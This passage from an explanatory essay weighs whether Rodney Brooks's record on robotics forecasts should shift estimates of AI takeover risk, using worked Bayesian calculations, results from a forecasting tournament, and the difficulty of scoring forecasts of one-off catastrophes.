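- A poor judge dismisses it 60% of the time either way, so a poor judge's opinion carries no information.

If the link is strong, perhaps 90% of good judges of takeover would have such a record on robots, but only 30% of poor ones. The chance that this forecaster is a good judge of takeover is then

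(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

A forecaster with a 75% chance of being a good judge would dismiss a real takeover with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30, and an imaginary one with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825. After the dismissal, the reader's chance of takeover becomes

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.825) = 3.9%.

If the link is weak, 60% of good judges and 55% of poor ones might have the same record. The same steps then give these results:

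| What the reader knows | Chance the forecaster is a good judge of takeover | Chance of takeover after the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 5.6% |
| Good record, weak link | 52% | 5.4% |
| Good record, strong link | 75% | 3.9% |

If skill at forecasting robotics is only weakly linked to skill at judging catastrophe, Brooks's record changes the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who doubted every claim of fast progress would have scored about as well as he did, so his "no earlier than" forecasts barely help distinguish good judges of robotics from poor ones, and they help even less with judges of AI takeover.

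In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either high or low estimates, so siding with them can't settle the matter. The finding doesn't show that accurate forecasters judge those risks badly, since nobody knows the right answers. It is also tentative, because it rests on 38 questions and participants of fairly similar skill.

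The best argument for giving Brooks's record some weight is that forecasters keep overestimating in the same ways. Musk and Hinton, who both warn that AI could be catastrophic, each saw an impressive demonstration and predicted that AI would do the whole job. If their warnings rest on the same kind of leap, Brooks's success in spotting it elsewhere is some reason to take his doubts seriously. His record is most relevant to takeover scenarios that depend on robots, such as those in which machines soon maintain power stations without people. The people who said capable robots would be here by now have a poor record on such predictions.

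However, none of the forecasts on his list is about AI takeover, and hardly any are about what AI software can do. Forecasters who doubted progress did well on laundry but badly on mathematics, so doubt is not reliable in itself. Even an accurate date for general AI might not help predict a catastrophe. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task better than people.

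A correct forecast of rapid progress in mathematics, like a correct forecast about robot hands, doesn't show that the forecaster understands AI takeover. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

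Forecasts of one-off disasters are especially hard to score. A few quiet years barely distinguish a small annual risk from none, and an AI takeover might leave nobody able to correct the score. Suppose one person thinks there is no chance of a takeover in any year, and another thinks the chance is 1% a year. The first would have been certain of seeing no takeover in the nine years from 2018 to 2026, while the second would have given that outcome a probability of 0.99⁹, or about 91%. Nine quiet years therefore favour the first person by a factor of only about 1.1, even though a 1% annual chance adds up to more than 50% over 70 years.

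Forecasters can still be tested on developments that might come earlier. The tournament asked, for example, whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Once the 2030 questions are resolved, the institute plans to check whether people who made accurate five-to-eight-year forecasts hold different views about the risks to humanity.
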